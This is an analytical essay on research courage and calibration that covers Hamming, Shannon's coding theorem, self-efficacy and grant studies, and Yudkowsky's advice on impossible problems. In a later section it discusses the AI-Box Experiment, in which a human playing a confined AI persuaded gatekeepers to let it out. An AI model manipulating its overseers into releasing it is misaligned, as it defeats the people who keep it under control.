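# Courage in research: Hamming's claim and its rationalist counterparts

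## What Hamming said about courage, and Shannon's proof

Courage, as advice to researchers, means believing that you can do important work and continuing to think about a problem when success looks unlikely. The American mathematician Richard Hamming gave the best-known version of this advice in a 1986 talk. His example of courage was Claude Shannon, the mathematician and engineer who founded information theory, the mathematical study of measuring and transmitting information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, later gave related advice to people working on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Many of his readers belonged to the rationalist community, a loose network of people who study how human judgement goes wrong and try to improve their own, mostly keeping in touch through blogs and forums. Hamming asked researchers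 to believe something about themselves, while Yudkowsky asked them to intend to solve the problem and to take responsibility for the outcome.

Rationalists prize calibration, the match between how likely you think things are and how often they happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them occur. Overconfidence means rating your chance of success, or your ability, higher than the evidence warrants. Few people who set out to do great work succeed, so telling all of them to believe they can looks like telling most of them to be overconfident.

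### The talk and the book

For part of the Second World War, Hamming ran computing machines for the physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. In 1946 he joined Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, where he shared an office with Shannon for a while. He later moved to the Naval Postgraduate School in California, and on March 7, 1986, he spoke to about 200 staff of Bell Communications Research in New Jersey. In that talk, *You And Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), he asked why so few scientists make significant contributions and why most of the others are forgotten.

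Hamming said he took up the question out of envy. At Los Alamos he saw Richard Feynman, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe up close, and wanted to know what separated "those who do and those who might have done". He read biographies, questioned colleagues and watched people at work for some forty years. His conclusions rest on an observant insider's anecdotes rather than the counts a study would provide.

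Courage is one of several traits Hamming lists, along with drive, independence and a tolerance for ambiguity. He told the audience that once you get your courage up "and believe that you can do important problems ..." and added, "If you think you can't, almost surely you are not going to." Hamming cannot have meant that belief is enough by itself, since he also says in the same talk that hard work, commitment and some luck are needed. His second claim is more plausible, because people who think a problem is beyond them don't start on it, or they stop early. Great scientists, he said, go forward under "incredible circumstances; they think and continue to think."

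Ten years later Hamming turned his course lectures into a book, *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, whose last chapter is a rewritten *You and Your Research*. In it he treats courage and confidence as the same property, one that a person can develop. He recommends looking at your successes and paying less attention to your failures than the usual advice about learning from mistakes suggests. He also recalls that Shannon, when playing chess, would advance his queen boldly and say, "I ain't scared of nothing." Hamming began repeating the line to himself when he was stuck, and says it sometimes helped him succeed.

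Hamming deliberately recommends counting successes and skimming over failures. Someone who does this will rate their own ability higher than their full record supports, which can easily lead to overconfidence. He defends this on practical grounds, because great research often involves long stretches without success and researchers need some way to get through them.

### The random coding argument

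The theorem Hamming admired concerns noisy channels. A channel is anything that carries a signal, such as a telephone wire, and noise is whatever corrupts the signal. Engineers of the 1940s fought noise by raising the power or repeating the message, as Guizzo (2003) recounts in *The Essential Message*, a history of how Shannon made his theory. Repetition reduces errors, but pushing them towards zero takes more and more repetition, so the rate of sending new information also falls towards zero.

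Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved that nobody has to pay that price. Every channel has a capacity, C, and at any rate below C there is a code that makes errors as rare as you like. He defined C as the largest possible value of the receiver's uncertainty about the input before the signal arrives, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a channel that flips each bit independently with probability p, this comes to

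C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If p is 0.11, C is about 0.5: each transmitted bit can carry at most half a bit of message.

A code is a list of codewords, one for every message the sender might send, and its rate R is the number of message bits per transmitted bit. If codewords are 1,000 bits long and the rate is 0.25, safely below capacity, each codeword stands for a 250-bit message, so the list needs 2²⁵⁰ codewords. Shannon chose them at random instead of designing them. A fair coin toss determines each bit of every codeword, and the sender and receiver get the same list.

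The sender transmits one codeword, and noise flips about 110 of its bits. The receiver looks for codewords that differ from the received string in at most 150 places. If there is exactly one, the receiver assumes the sender sent it.

This can fail if the noise flips more than 150 bits. The probability of that is below 0.0006 by the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how likely the total of many independent events is to stray far from its average. It can also fail if another codeword lies within 150 flips of the string that arrived. About 2⁶¹⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings lie that close, so a codeword made by coin tosses has a chance of about 2⁻³⁹⁰ of being one of them. With 2²⁵⁰ codewords on the list, the expected number of wrong ones that close is about 2⁻¹⁴⁰, which is negligible.

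Both figures are averages over all the codes that the coin might have produced, so the average code errs less than 0.06% of the time. At least one code must do as well as this, or the average would be higher. At most one code in ten can have an error rate ten times the average or more. The old remedy at the same rate, sending each bit four times and having the receiver take the majority, gets about 3.4% of the message bits wrong, and only about two 250-bit messages in 10,000 arrive intact.

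The same argument works for any rate R below the capacity C, provided the codewords are long enough. With a search radius just above the expected number of flips, the expected number of wrong codewords within that radius shrinks roughly like 2 to the power −n(C − R) as the codeword length n grows.

The proof does not specify which code to use. Shannon called it "not a pure existence proof" but acknowledged that it had some of the same deficiencies, and that building a code by its method was generally impractical. A random list of 2²⁵⁰ codewords has more than 10⁷⁵ entries, far too many to write down or to search each time a message arrives. His paper also includes a code simple enough to use by hand, found by a method of Hamming's. It adds three check bits to every four message bits, and the receiver recomputes three sums that together give the position of a wrong bit. However, it corrects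 only one error in each block of seven bits.

In *Claude Elwood Shannon (1916–2001)*, by Golomb, Berlekamp and colleagues, Robert Gallager recalls that Shannon later showed almost any code would work very well, and that the hard part was finding a decoder someone could build. Andrew Viterbi writes in the same collection that engineers then needed half a century to get practical codes close to capacity. One of the methods that succeeded grew out of an idea Gallager had published in 1963, before computers were fast enough to use it.

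### Courage or skill?

According to Hamming, Shannon wanted a method of coding but did not know what to do. He made a random code, got stuck, and then asked "the impossible question" of how the average random code would perform. Hamming thought only a man of "infinite courage" could have dared to think that way.

The mathematics gives little support to the idea that Shannon's proof took courage. Averaging over every possible code is much easier than analysing one, though it sounds harder. When codewords are chosen by coin tosses, a wrong codeword has no connection with the string that arrived, so the chance of a mix-up can be found by counting strings. Analysing a particular code requires working out how all its codewords lie in relation to each other. Shannon needed exceptional skill to see that averaging was easier, but once he had seen it, he needed no special courage to do the calculation.

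The years before the proof are better evidence for Hamming, because Shannon kept thinking about the problem for eight years with little encouragement. He told Price (1984), an engineer who interviewed him about the origins of the theory, that he began modelling information as a random process in 1940 and did much of the work at home. The British mathematician Alan Turing, who visited Bell Labs in 1943 and talked with him in the cafeteria, did not think his ideas were heading in the right direction. In 1947 Shannon asked his colleague Brockway McMillan for help in proving a theorem about reliable communication, and sketched a fan of lines joining inputs to outputs. Guizzo reports that McMillan found the ideas obscure and could not help. The finished result contradicted what most communication engineers believed.

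It is less clear that belief in himself kept Shannon going. In March 1952 he gave his colleagues at Bell Labs a talk called "Creative Thinking", whose text Soni (2017) published in *Claude Shannon's "Creative Thinking" Speech*. Shannon said a researcher needs training, intelligence and motivation, and by motivation he meant curiosity, a constructive dissatisfaction with how things are, and pleasure in a neat result. He then listed tricks for getting unstuck: simplify the problem, find a similar one with a known answer, restate it, generalise it, break it into small steps, or work backwards from the solution. He did not list courage, but asking about all codes at once, when one code is too hard, fits quite well under restating and generalising.

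Shannon's later interviews agree with the talk. He told Price that he was "very seldom interested in applications" and cared more about whether a problem was elegant. He told Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, that curiosity had moved him more than prizes or money. When Liversidge raised an early review that had questioned his rigour, Shannon said, "I was confident I was correct". But he had already proved the theorem by then, so this was not the same as believing beforehand that he would prove it.

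Shannon's silence about courage doesn't show that he lacked it, since fearless people may not think to mention it. His memory doesn't settle the question either. When Price asked whether the fan diagrams, the picture behind the random coding argument, had come out of his wartime work on ciphers, he answered, "Well, I have no idea." The record does suggest that he worked on problems because he enjoyed them, and so had less to fear from failing at them. McMillan remembered him as a strong chess player whom most colleagues did not care to face twice, so his boldness with his queen may have come from skill rather than courage.

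### Where courage applies, and where it comes from

Hamming called a problem important only if someone had an attack on it, meaning a reasonable way to start, however valuable a solution would be. He said that while he was at Bell Labs, nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. Any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, but they were not important in his sense because no one had an attack. In the book, he softens this slightly and calls a possible attack part of what makes a problem important. He said great scientists keep ten to twenty important problems in mind, wait for an attack on one of them, and drop everything else when it appears.

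This limits the advice about courage to the time after a person has found a way to begin and before they know whether it will work. Shannon's random code was an attack in this sense, though by Hamming's account Shannon tried it because he had nothing better.

The other limit concerns theories. Hamming said a scientist must believe a theory enough to go ahead with it and doubt it enough to notice its faults. He cited Charles Darwin, who wrote down every piece of evidence against his own views because he would otherwise forget it. For self-confidence, the book recommends the reverse, which is to dwell less on failures. A researcher can follow both rules by keeping "I can do this" separate from "this idea is right", though that is hard in the middle of a long project built on one's own idea.

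Hamming's examples suggest that courage comes from earlier success. He had thought so little of a colleague named Albert Clogston that he would have fired him. Clogston's manager kept him on, and Clogston invented the Clogston cable, then had a steady stream of good ideas. "One success brought him confidence and courage," Hamming said. But Clogston invented the cable while he still lacked the courage that Hamming calls almost indispensable, and his later ideas may owe as much to what he had learned, or to the better treatment that success brings, as to any change in his beliefs.

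A questioner at Hamming's talk *You and Your Research* (printed in the *New School Economic Review* in 2008) worried that young scientists no longer dared to take risks. Hamming answered that his own generation had come out of a desperate war that it won. "We had reasons for having courage," he said, and he attributed the great productivity of Bell Labs from the late 1940s through the 1950s to that courage. He refused to blame younger people for lacking what circumstances had given him. He also said that the war had forced his generation to learn things it would not have chosen to learn, so its skill grew along with its courage. Victory cannot explain the courage of his main example, Shannon, who had worked out much of information theory before the war ended.

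Success could also do harm. Hamming thought fame "did Shannon in" because anything smaller than information theory then looked unworthy. Great scientists who will only work on great problems, he argued, neglect the small problems that can grow into them. When Shannon left Bell Labs in 1956, Hamming told friends that Shannon's scientific career was over, and thirty years later he still thought so. Shannon gave Liversidge a milder explanation for leaving the field: "I just developed different interests." Hamming's verdict is too harsh, because at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology Shannon went on to prove important bounds on how quickly errors can fall as codes get longer. But if Hamming was even partly right, the kind of success that made Clogston bolder restricted Shannon, who Hamming said had courage "supremely".

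Hamming admitted that his sample was biased. People who had done first-class work told him the struggle for greatness was worth it, but he had "never dared" to ask those who had not. He was talking about happiness, but the problem is more serious for his claim about courage. He did know able colleagues who had achieved little, and he blamed their lack of drive, their quarrels with the system and their choice of unimportant problems. He describes nobody who had Shannon's nerve, worked on a good problem for eight years and failed to solve it. Such people may have been rare at Bell Labs, or he may never have thought of them as courageous, because he judged who had courage after he knew who had succeeded.

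## Does confidence lead to better research?

A researcher who expects to succeed may choose a harder problem, stay with it longer, or think better while working on it. But success can also make people confident, as Hamming thought it did for Clogston. In that case, confident people will have better records even if their confidence does nothing. Testing Hamming's claim therefore means measuring confidence before the results are in.

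The American philosopher William James, in *The Sentiment Of Rationality*, gave the classic argument that a belief can help to make itself true. He imagined being stuck on a mountain in the Alps, where the only escape is a terrible leap. He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. If he feels sure of himself, he keeps his nerve and lands safely, but if he doubts, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls. James did not think this worked for everything. Wishing can't change the future movements of the stars or the facts of history, and only clouds our judgement of them.

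Most research problems are partly like the leap and partly like the stars. Confidence doesn't affect whether a theorem is true, but it may affect whether a particular person works on it long enough to prove it. The problems most like the leap are those a researcher has the skill to solve and will solve by carrying on, such as an experiment that needs months of adjustment. Even then, the researcher can usually work on something else, whereas James's climber has no other way off the mountain and so loses nothing by believing he can make the leap.

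### Safe work and long shots

Suppose safe work is worth 5 units, an important result is worth 100, and a failed attempt at one is worth nothing. The risky project then has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above 5%.

Suppose a timid researcher has an 8% chance of success but believes it is 3%. The project is worth 8 units on average, but the researcher values it at 3 and wrongly declines it. A bold researcher has a 1% chance but believes it is 30%, and so wrongly accepts a project worth 1 unit after valuing it at 30. More confidence would help the timid researcher if it raised the estimate above 5%, but the bold researcher already has far too much. If belief also improves the odds, as it does for the climber, the improvement matters most near the 5% threshold. Going from 4% to 6% makes a project worth doing, while going from 1% to 2% still leaves it below the threshold.

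Persistence works in a similar way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that present methods can solve a problem, and that if they can, each year of work has an even chance of succeeding. The first year then has a 10% chance of success. Each failure is evidence that the methods don't work, so the chance falls to 5.6% in the second year and 2.9% in the third. A calibrated researcher stops after two years. Someone who starts out 80% sure that the methods will work, but learns from failure just as well, stops after six. The four extra years have about a 5.5% chance of producing the result, so they are worth 5.5 units, but they can displace safe work worth 20 units. Shannon enjoyed his eight years on information theory and did other work alongside it, so he sacrificed much less by persisting than this model assumes.

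### Confidence and effort in the laboratory

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task. In hundreds of studies, people with more self-efficacy perform better. But able people have good reason to be confident, so comparing different people doesn't show how much their confidence contributed. Following the same person over many attempts is more informative.

Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*, combined the results of studies that did this. The correlation between a person's confidence and their later performance was 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. People who practise a task tend to get better and more confident together, and when Sitzmann and Yeo corrected for this steady trend, the correlation fell to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation between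 past performance and later confidence was 0.40, and 0.30 after the same correction. They concluded that confidence is mainly a product of past performance. The correction may go too far, since it also removes any steady improvement that confidence caused, but the evidence that performance affects confidence is clearly stronger than the evidence that confidence affects performance.

Some experiments suggest that confidence can make people think worse. In *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) raised the confidence of 43 of 87 undergraduates playing an analytic game, and those students did worse in the next round. In a second study, with 104 students, confidence made players too sure that they had understood the feedback from earlier games, and they made more logical errors.

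A later experiment separated the decision to try from the effort that follows. Vancouver, More and Yoder (2008), in *Self-efficacy and resource allocation*, had students click on squares that moved around a screen. Before each round, the students learned how big the square would be and chose how long to spend on it, from zero to ten seconds. They often skipped the smallest squares, which they doubted they could hit, but when they tried for a small square, they gave it more time than they gave a large one. Confidence made them more willing to try for a square but less inclined to spend time on it, which was sensible here because the large squares really were easier.

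Beck and Schmidt (2015), in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, argue that confident people spend less time on a task to save time for others. When they gave people a mathematics test, confidence reduced the time spent on questions most clearly when time was short. They expected confident people to work harder when they had plenty of time, and a scientist with a permanent job is closer to that situation.

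Albert Bandura, the psychologist who developed the idea of self-efficacy, regarded the negative results as artefacts of the studies' methods. *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), which put his side of the dispute, cites nine meta-analyses in which confidence went with better performance. Both sides accept that confident people take on harder goals. The experiments leave in doubt whether confidence improves the work itself, and games with quick feedback are a poor guide to its effect on research, where someone who has misread the evidence may not find out for years.

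### Scientists who were nearly funded

If early success builds confidence and confidence improves research, scientists who win their first big grants should do better research over their careers than equally good scientists who don't. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) examined junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 for grants averaging $1.3 million. It compared 561 who scored just above the funding line with 623 who scored just below it. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly in any way the researchers measured.

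The scientists who narrowly lost and stayed in the NIH system went on to produce a larger share of highly cited papers. Over the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. Both groups published about the same number of papers per person.

But near misses also drove people out, with a 12.6% chance of leaving the NIH system for good. If the least able left, the survivors would look better without having improved. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed enough narrow winners to match the losses, choosing those with the most papers and the fewest hits. The near-miss group still performed better.

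Rejection may still not have been good for the near-miss group as a whole. A year after the decision, the share of near-miss scientists still active was 11.2 percentage points lower than the share of narrow winners. If every narrow winner had stayed and the near-miss scientists who left produced nothing, the near-miss group's 21% advantage would shrink to about 7% per original applicant. The advantage would be smaller if many winners also left, and larger if the near-miss scientists who left did good work elsewhere.

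A larger replication casts doubt on the benefit even for those who stayed. The replication covered more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programmes in four countries, according to Times Higher Education's *Help ‘near miss’ researchers reapply for funding, says study* (2025). The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports little robust evidence across funders that a setback makes scientists stronger. Selection may explain the original result if rejected scientists with highly cited work are the most likely to apply again.

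The replication did confirm the Matthew effect, the tendency of early success to bring more success. Scientists who had won funding before got more of it later, mainly because they applied more often. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a competition in which applicants just above the funding cutoff later received more than twice as much funding as those just below it, partly because those who missed it stopped competing. This fits Hamming's view that success keeps people going. But these studies didn't measure confidence, and a grant also pays for staff, equipment and the time to write the next application.

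### How often scientists take risks

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans measured risk-taking in biomedical chemistry. They built a network of chemicals from about 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals whenever they appeared in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in published work repeated known ones, 12.4% joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the network. Scientists may attempt risky work more often than these figures suggest, because projects that fail tend to go unpublished.

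Riskier papers received more citations. Papers that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. A project seeking a new link can therefore expect at least as many citations as a safe project only if its chance of success is at least 76% of the safe project's (8.38 / 11.00). For a new chemical, the threshold is 65%. Foster and colleagues thought risky projects were unlikely to succeed that often, and concluded that the extra citations do not make up for the risk. Their data contain no failed projects, so this conclusion rests on their judgement of how often risky projects succeed.

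They also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes had introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists. This agrees with Hamming's impression of great scientists, but the sample is biased in the same way as his, because prizes go to people whose risky work succeeded.

This kind of caution can have causes other than a lack of courage. Unlike the timid researcher in the model, who misjudges the odds, a scientist may judge them correctly and still decline a project because failure would end their career. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites evidence that NIH reviewers penalise applicants for changing direction when they renew a grant. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) adds that caution can spread even if nobody prefers it. In its model, successful research groups train the next generation, but a group whose gamble succeeded may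 be unable to pass on its success, which was partly luck. Encouraging scientists to believe in themselves does not remove these causes. According to Wang, the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work comes from a scheme that tolerated failure over a long period.

### Dantzig's homework

The best-known story in favour of confidence is about George Dantzig, who later invented the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under many constraints. By his own account, he arrived late to a class taught by the statistician Jerzy Neyman at Berkeley in 1939 and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. They seemed a little harder than usual, and when he handed in his solutions some days later, he apologised for taking so long. About six weeks later, Neyman told him that both had been famous unsolved problems in statistics.

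Dantzig may have succeeded because he didn't know the problems were supposed to be too hard, as people who tell this story suggest, but one case cannot show that. He was exceptionally able and might have solved them anyway. The statistician Abraham Wald later proved the main result of the second problem independently, as new research, without mistaking it for homework. Any students who made Dantzig's mistake with an open problem and failed to solve it had no reason to tell anyone.

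Dantzig also misjudged the problems, not his own ability. He thought they were routine, so he needed no courage to try them. The biologist Martin Schwartz describes the opposite experience in *The importance of stupidity in scientific research*. As a graduate student, he took a problem to Henry Taube, a chemist who won the Nobel Prize two years later, and Taube didn't know how to solve it. Schwartz concluded that nobody did and that he would have to solve it himself, which he did in a couple of days by trying a few things. He advises students to get used to feeling stupid, which would let them persist without first believing they are likely to succeed.

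### Can a field gain from overconfidence?

The simplest objection to Hamming's advice is that it will lead some people to act like the model's bold researcher, who gives up safe work for a 1% chance. A speaker cannot direct the advice only at timid researchers, and overconfident ones may be the quickest to accept it.

Survivorship bias makes the advice look better than it is. If 1,000 confident researchers each have a 1% chance of success, about ten will succeed. An interviewer who meets only those ten will hear that they all believed in themselves, but so did the 990 who failed. This undermines Hamming's promise to people who believe they can do important work, but not his warning to those who think they can't.

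One reply is that science needs people who overrate their chances, even if most of them are worse off for it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting overconfidence, made an exception for researchers in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He thought that scientists who could not exaggerate the importance of their work would lose heart after repeated failure. But a scientist can overrate the importance of a project while correctly judging its chance of success.

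In the model, the reply works when the attempt is worth more to the field than safe work. Suppose the important result is worth 100 units to the researcher, in credit and career, and 1,000 to the field, while safe work is worth 5 to each. At a true chance of 1%, the attempt is worth an average of 1 unit to the researcher and 10 to the field. A bold researcher who mistakenly chooses it over safe work loses 4 units on average, while the field gains 5. At a true chance of 0.1%, the field loses as well, and an overconfident person is poor at telling the two cases apart.

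In a laboratory experiment for *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) used easy or hard general knowledge quizzes to raise or lower people's confidence, then had them work in teams on a task where effort produced more for those with more ability. Overconfident people worked harder and left less of the effort to others, and their teams earned more. But extra effort reliably produced something in that task, whereas it may produce nothing on a problem that nobody can yet solve.

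Scientists can also end up trying unpopular approaches without misjudging the odds. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher modelled scientists choosing between a promising method and a less promising one. The field does better if some of them take the less promising method, since one more person on a crowded approach adds little. Scientists who only want credit will spread out to some extent, because those who choose the less promising method face fewer rivals. Overconfidence could even make the field do worse, by drawing too many people to the same famous problem.

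Conviction would be more useful to a field if it reflected knowledge that others lacked. Wang tested something close to this on 10,625 papers rejected by a machine learning conference. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery at picking work that others later cited, while choosing those with the highest average score did clearly better. The reviewers were judging other people's work. Authors may know more about their own, but they also have more reason to deceive themselves about it.

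### When attempts are cheap

In the model, trying something hard means giving up 5 units of safe work. If it meant giving up only 0.05 units, an attempt would be worth making at any chance of success above 0.05%. The timid researcher who puts the chance at 3% and the bold one who puts it at 30% would both go ahead, and both would be right to, even if the true chance were 1%.

Mathematics moved a long way in this direction in 2026. At the start of August, OpenAI released AI solutions, for less than $2,000 each, to ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without making progress. In October it released results from a much larger run. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000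 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI announced solutions or progress on 372, or about 9%. Knowing the number of attempts makes it possible to calculate a success rate, which Hamming could not do from interviews with great scientists. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) builds this count into its design by giving AI systems a fixed budget for each of 68 open problems.

Users sometimes urge AI systems to be ambitious, much as Hamming urged his audience. Willison noted that when Anthropic had its model Claude look for weaknesses in cryptography, the prompts included the words "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Nobody can tell whether those words helped without a run that left them out.

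When attempting a problem takes little effort, people also gain less from working on it privately for years. Willison quotes Jake Boggan, who worked on and off for 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a problem in graph theory, and then learned that OpenAI's October release contained a proof. "I spent thousands of hours on that problem," Boggan wrote. "I really enjoyed it."

The problems in OpenAI's run came from a list, so someone had already decided that they were worth solving. In *Advice for young researchers*, the AI researcher Julian Togelius (2026) finds that agents typically produce a fairly solid but boring paper on a minor problem, whether they are given a research idea or asked to come up with one. He expects students to need taste in questions and a real understanding of their subject more than technical skill, and he tells them to do what is uncomfortable and uncertain. A researcher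 who follows this advice still has to commit time to a question before knowing whether it is good, and more experiments will not always settle that quickly.

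## Yudkowsky's advice on problems that look impossible

Hamming told researchers to wait for an attack before committing to a problem, but Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for people who have no attack and think they can't wait for one. In 2008 he was working on what he called Friendly AI, an artificial intelligence that would be smarter than humans and safe for them. People in the field told him it was impossible. In a blog post that October, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he agreed with them and explained why he was carrying on.

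Yudkowsky usually used "impossible" to mean "I see no way to do this", which is a much weaker claim than a mathematical proof that no way exists. Such a problem may look less impossible after a year or five years of study. *On Doing the Impossible* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains that someone who is confused about a subject will search their mind for solutions and find none, but this doesn't tell them how much work will remain once the confusion clears. One reader suggested public-key cryptography as an example of a problem that looks impossible but can be solved. It lets people tell the whole world how to encrypt messages to them without enabling anyone else to decrypt those messages.

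Another reader, Phil Goetz, objected that science began when some philosophers gave up on impossible problems and turned to ones they might solve. That work, he said, eventually led to answers to most of the impossible problems. His argument is close to Hamming's rule, and the history of science largely supports it. But it suits people who are free to choose their problems, and Yudkowsky thought humanity's survival might depend on solving this one.

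### Four levels of effort

Yudkowsky illustrated his advice with the AI-Box Experiment, a game in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to let it out. The gatekeeper would win $10 from Yudkowsky by refusing until time ran out.

Yudkowsky ranked four levels of effort. The first is *tsuyoku naritai*, Japanese for "I want to become stronger". A player who loses tries to do better next time, but that may take too long, and some problems allow only one attempt. The second, *isshokenmei*, is a desperate effort, as if your life were at stake, but it can just put more force into methods that don't work. The third is an extraordinary effort, which means leaving your comfort zone and trying things nobody trained you to do. But a player can brainstorm wild ideas for five minutes, see that none is good enough, and truthfully report having made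 an extraordinary effort while still in the box.

At the fourth level, the goal is to get out of the box. Someone who sets out to win has to keep looking when their ideas run out, whereas someone who sets out to make an effort can stop there, because they have already made one. Yudkowsky called the first attitude "intent to solve" and thought many people only intend to have tried, so that nobody can blame them.

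Yudkowsky himself raised the objection that a player can't simply choose to win, because the gatekeeper can keep saying no. "True," he replied. "Now shut up and do the impossible." This doesn't answer the objection, but the advice can still be useful because it keeps people from giving up after a short, failed search, though it gives them no rule for when to stop.

### Keeping the obstacles in view

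Hamming wanted researchers to believe they could succeed. Yudkowsky said he was not telling his readers to add even "one iota of credibility" to their true estimate of their chances. He thought faith in success was a way to escape the discomfort of the problem, and that people who had it might not try very hard. Vancouver's experiments provide some evidence for this, since students made more logical errors when they felt confident.

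Hamming recommended dwelling on successes, whereas Yudkowsky advised keeping in mind the reasons to expect failure, because any real solution has to overcome them. People who heard that Yudkowsky had won the game guessed that he had threatened to destroy the world or offered the gatekeeper a trillion dollars. Anyone who kept in mind that a gatekeeper can say no to both would have rejected these ideas and gone on searching.

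Yudkowsky added that people who can say exactly what makes a problem impossible have often nearly solved it. Shannon's theorem is a good example. Engineers faced a trade-off between errors and speed, but stated precisely, it was a fact about repeating messages. That left open whether some other code could avoid it.

### What the AI-Box games can prove

Yudkowsky played five games, winning the first three and losing the last two. The first two were for $10 and $20. People then began offering him thousands of dollars, and he played the later games for much more. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, and he revealed only that there was no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way". He stopped after the two defeats because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He had made a desperate effort in those games, and losing wrecked him for that day and the next.

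Even one win shows that people can be wrong when they think nothing could persuade them. It also shows that onlookers' failure to imagine how to do something is weak evidence that nobody can do it. The secrecy matters little to these limited points if you trust the players.

The games are much weaker evidence for the advice. Yudkowsky admitted that the task "never did seem like an impossible problem to me", so he never had to set out to win a game that seemed impossible. He was also trying desperately when he lost, so determination doesn't explain why he won some games and lost others. Three wins in five games are consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Because the conversations are secret, nobody else can check how much his wins depended on attitude and how much on skill at persuasion.

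### Can you intend to succeed without expecting to?

People can intend to do something they don't expect to achieve. A goalkeeper facing a penalty intends to save it, while knowing that most penalties go in. But Yudkowsky also wrote that if you believe you will fail, you won't hold yourself to a high enough standard, which makes his position harder to follow. Someone who honestly estimates a 1% chance of success does believe they will fail, and he forbids them to raise the estimate. A researcher may also need to keep up the intention for years, rather than the few seconds a goalkeeper needs.

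Nate Soares, who later led the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, argued in his 2014 essay "Dark Arts of Rationality" that a false belief can be useful if you keep it separate from the rest of your thinking. He believed in one part of his mind that nothing was beyond his grasp, while knowing in another that this was untrue. But researchers constantly make decisions that depend on their chances of success, such as whether to check a result again or spend another year on a problem, and the false belief could easily influence those decisions.

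Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, drew a more useful distinction in her 2024 essay "Believing In" between believing in a project, which means backing it with your effort or resources, and predicting that it will succeed. You can believe in a friend's new restaurant and help paint it without deceiving yourself, even if you think it will probably close.

Even so, the two are hard to separate. In a 2013 online discussion, Salamon told Yudkowsky that she remembered him saying, roughly, that it would be hard to do focused research on Friendly AI while estimating a 1% chance of success. She added that she had never heard him endorse a false belief, and he firmly denied that he would knowingly hold one. But if a low estimate made it harder for him to work, he had a motive to avoid making one.

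The most practical solution is to estimate the odds when choosing a problem, work on it until a date set in advance with the full intention of solving it, and then estimate the odds again. This adds the stopping rule that Yudkowsky's advice lacks.

### The charge of overconfidence

When people asked how likely he was to build a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky said in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* that he didn't know how to answer. The chance depended heavily on his own choices and on things nobody had yet discovered, so any estimate would be wildly unstable. That is a good reason to give a wide range rather than no estimate, because donors and colleagues had to choose between his project and others and needed at least a rough idea of its chances.

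Carl Shulman, a researcher who knew him well, pressed him on this in the 2013 discussion. Shulman pointed out that entrepreneurs who fail are overconfident, just like those who succeed, and that confidence isn't accurate just because it motivates people. He also listed projects of Yudkowsky's that had achieved little. Yudkowsky replied that people who judge a project by the usual success rate for its type can't tell which seemingly impossible things someone will achieve.

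Yudkowsky's *Hero Licensing* (2017) develops this reply as an imaginary conversation set in 2010, when he was starting a Harry Potter story. The story became the most reviewed of more than 500,000 such stories on its site, and helped bring a mathematics Olympiad gold medallist to his organisation's workshops. In the conversation, his younger self gives a success like this a 10% chance, while a critic called Pat Modesto gives it 0.1%. Pat reasons that about 5,000 of the stories are serious competition and that Yudkowsky might reach the top tenth of those. That would give him a 1 in 500 chance of being the best, or about 1 in 1,000 if other sites count.

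Yudkowsky's character accuses Pat of demanding a "hero license", proof that he already has the status to attempt something so ambitious. Pat fairly replies that this accusation doesn't justify the 10% estimate. Pat then multiplies the chances that Yudkowsky will stay enthusiastic, write fast enough, produce the story he imagines and learn as he goes, and gets 5%. Yudkowsky has the better argument here. The chances aren't independent, because a writer who stays enthusiastic is more likely to write quickly. A project can also succeed even if one step goes badly.

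The dialogue is poor evidence that Yudkowsky was well calibrated about his ambitions. He wrote most of it in 2014, after the story had succeeded, and Shulman didn't remember hearing the prediction early on. His character mentions a calibration test in which nine of his ten 90% ranges contained the right answer. Someone whose ranges were right only 70% of the time would do at least that well in about 15% of such tests. Even if the 10% estimate was sincere, one success can't show whether it was accurate. Judging that would require a list of his long shots, with the odds he gave each one beforehand.

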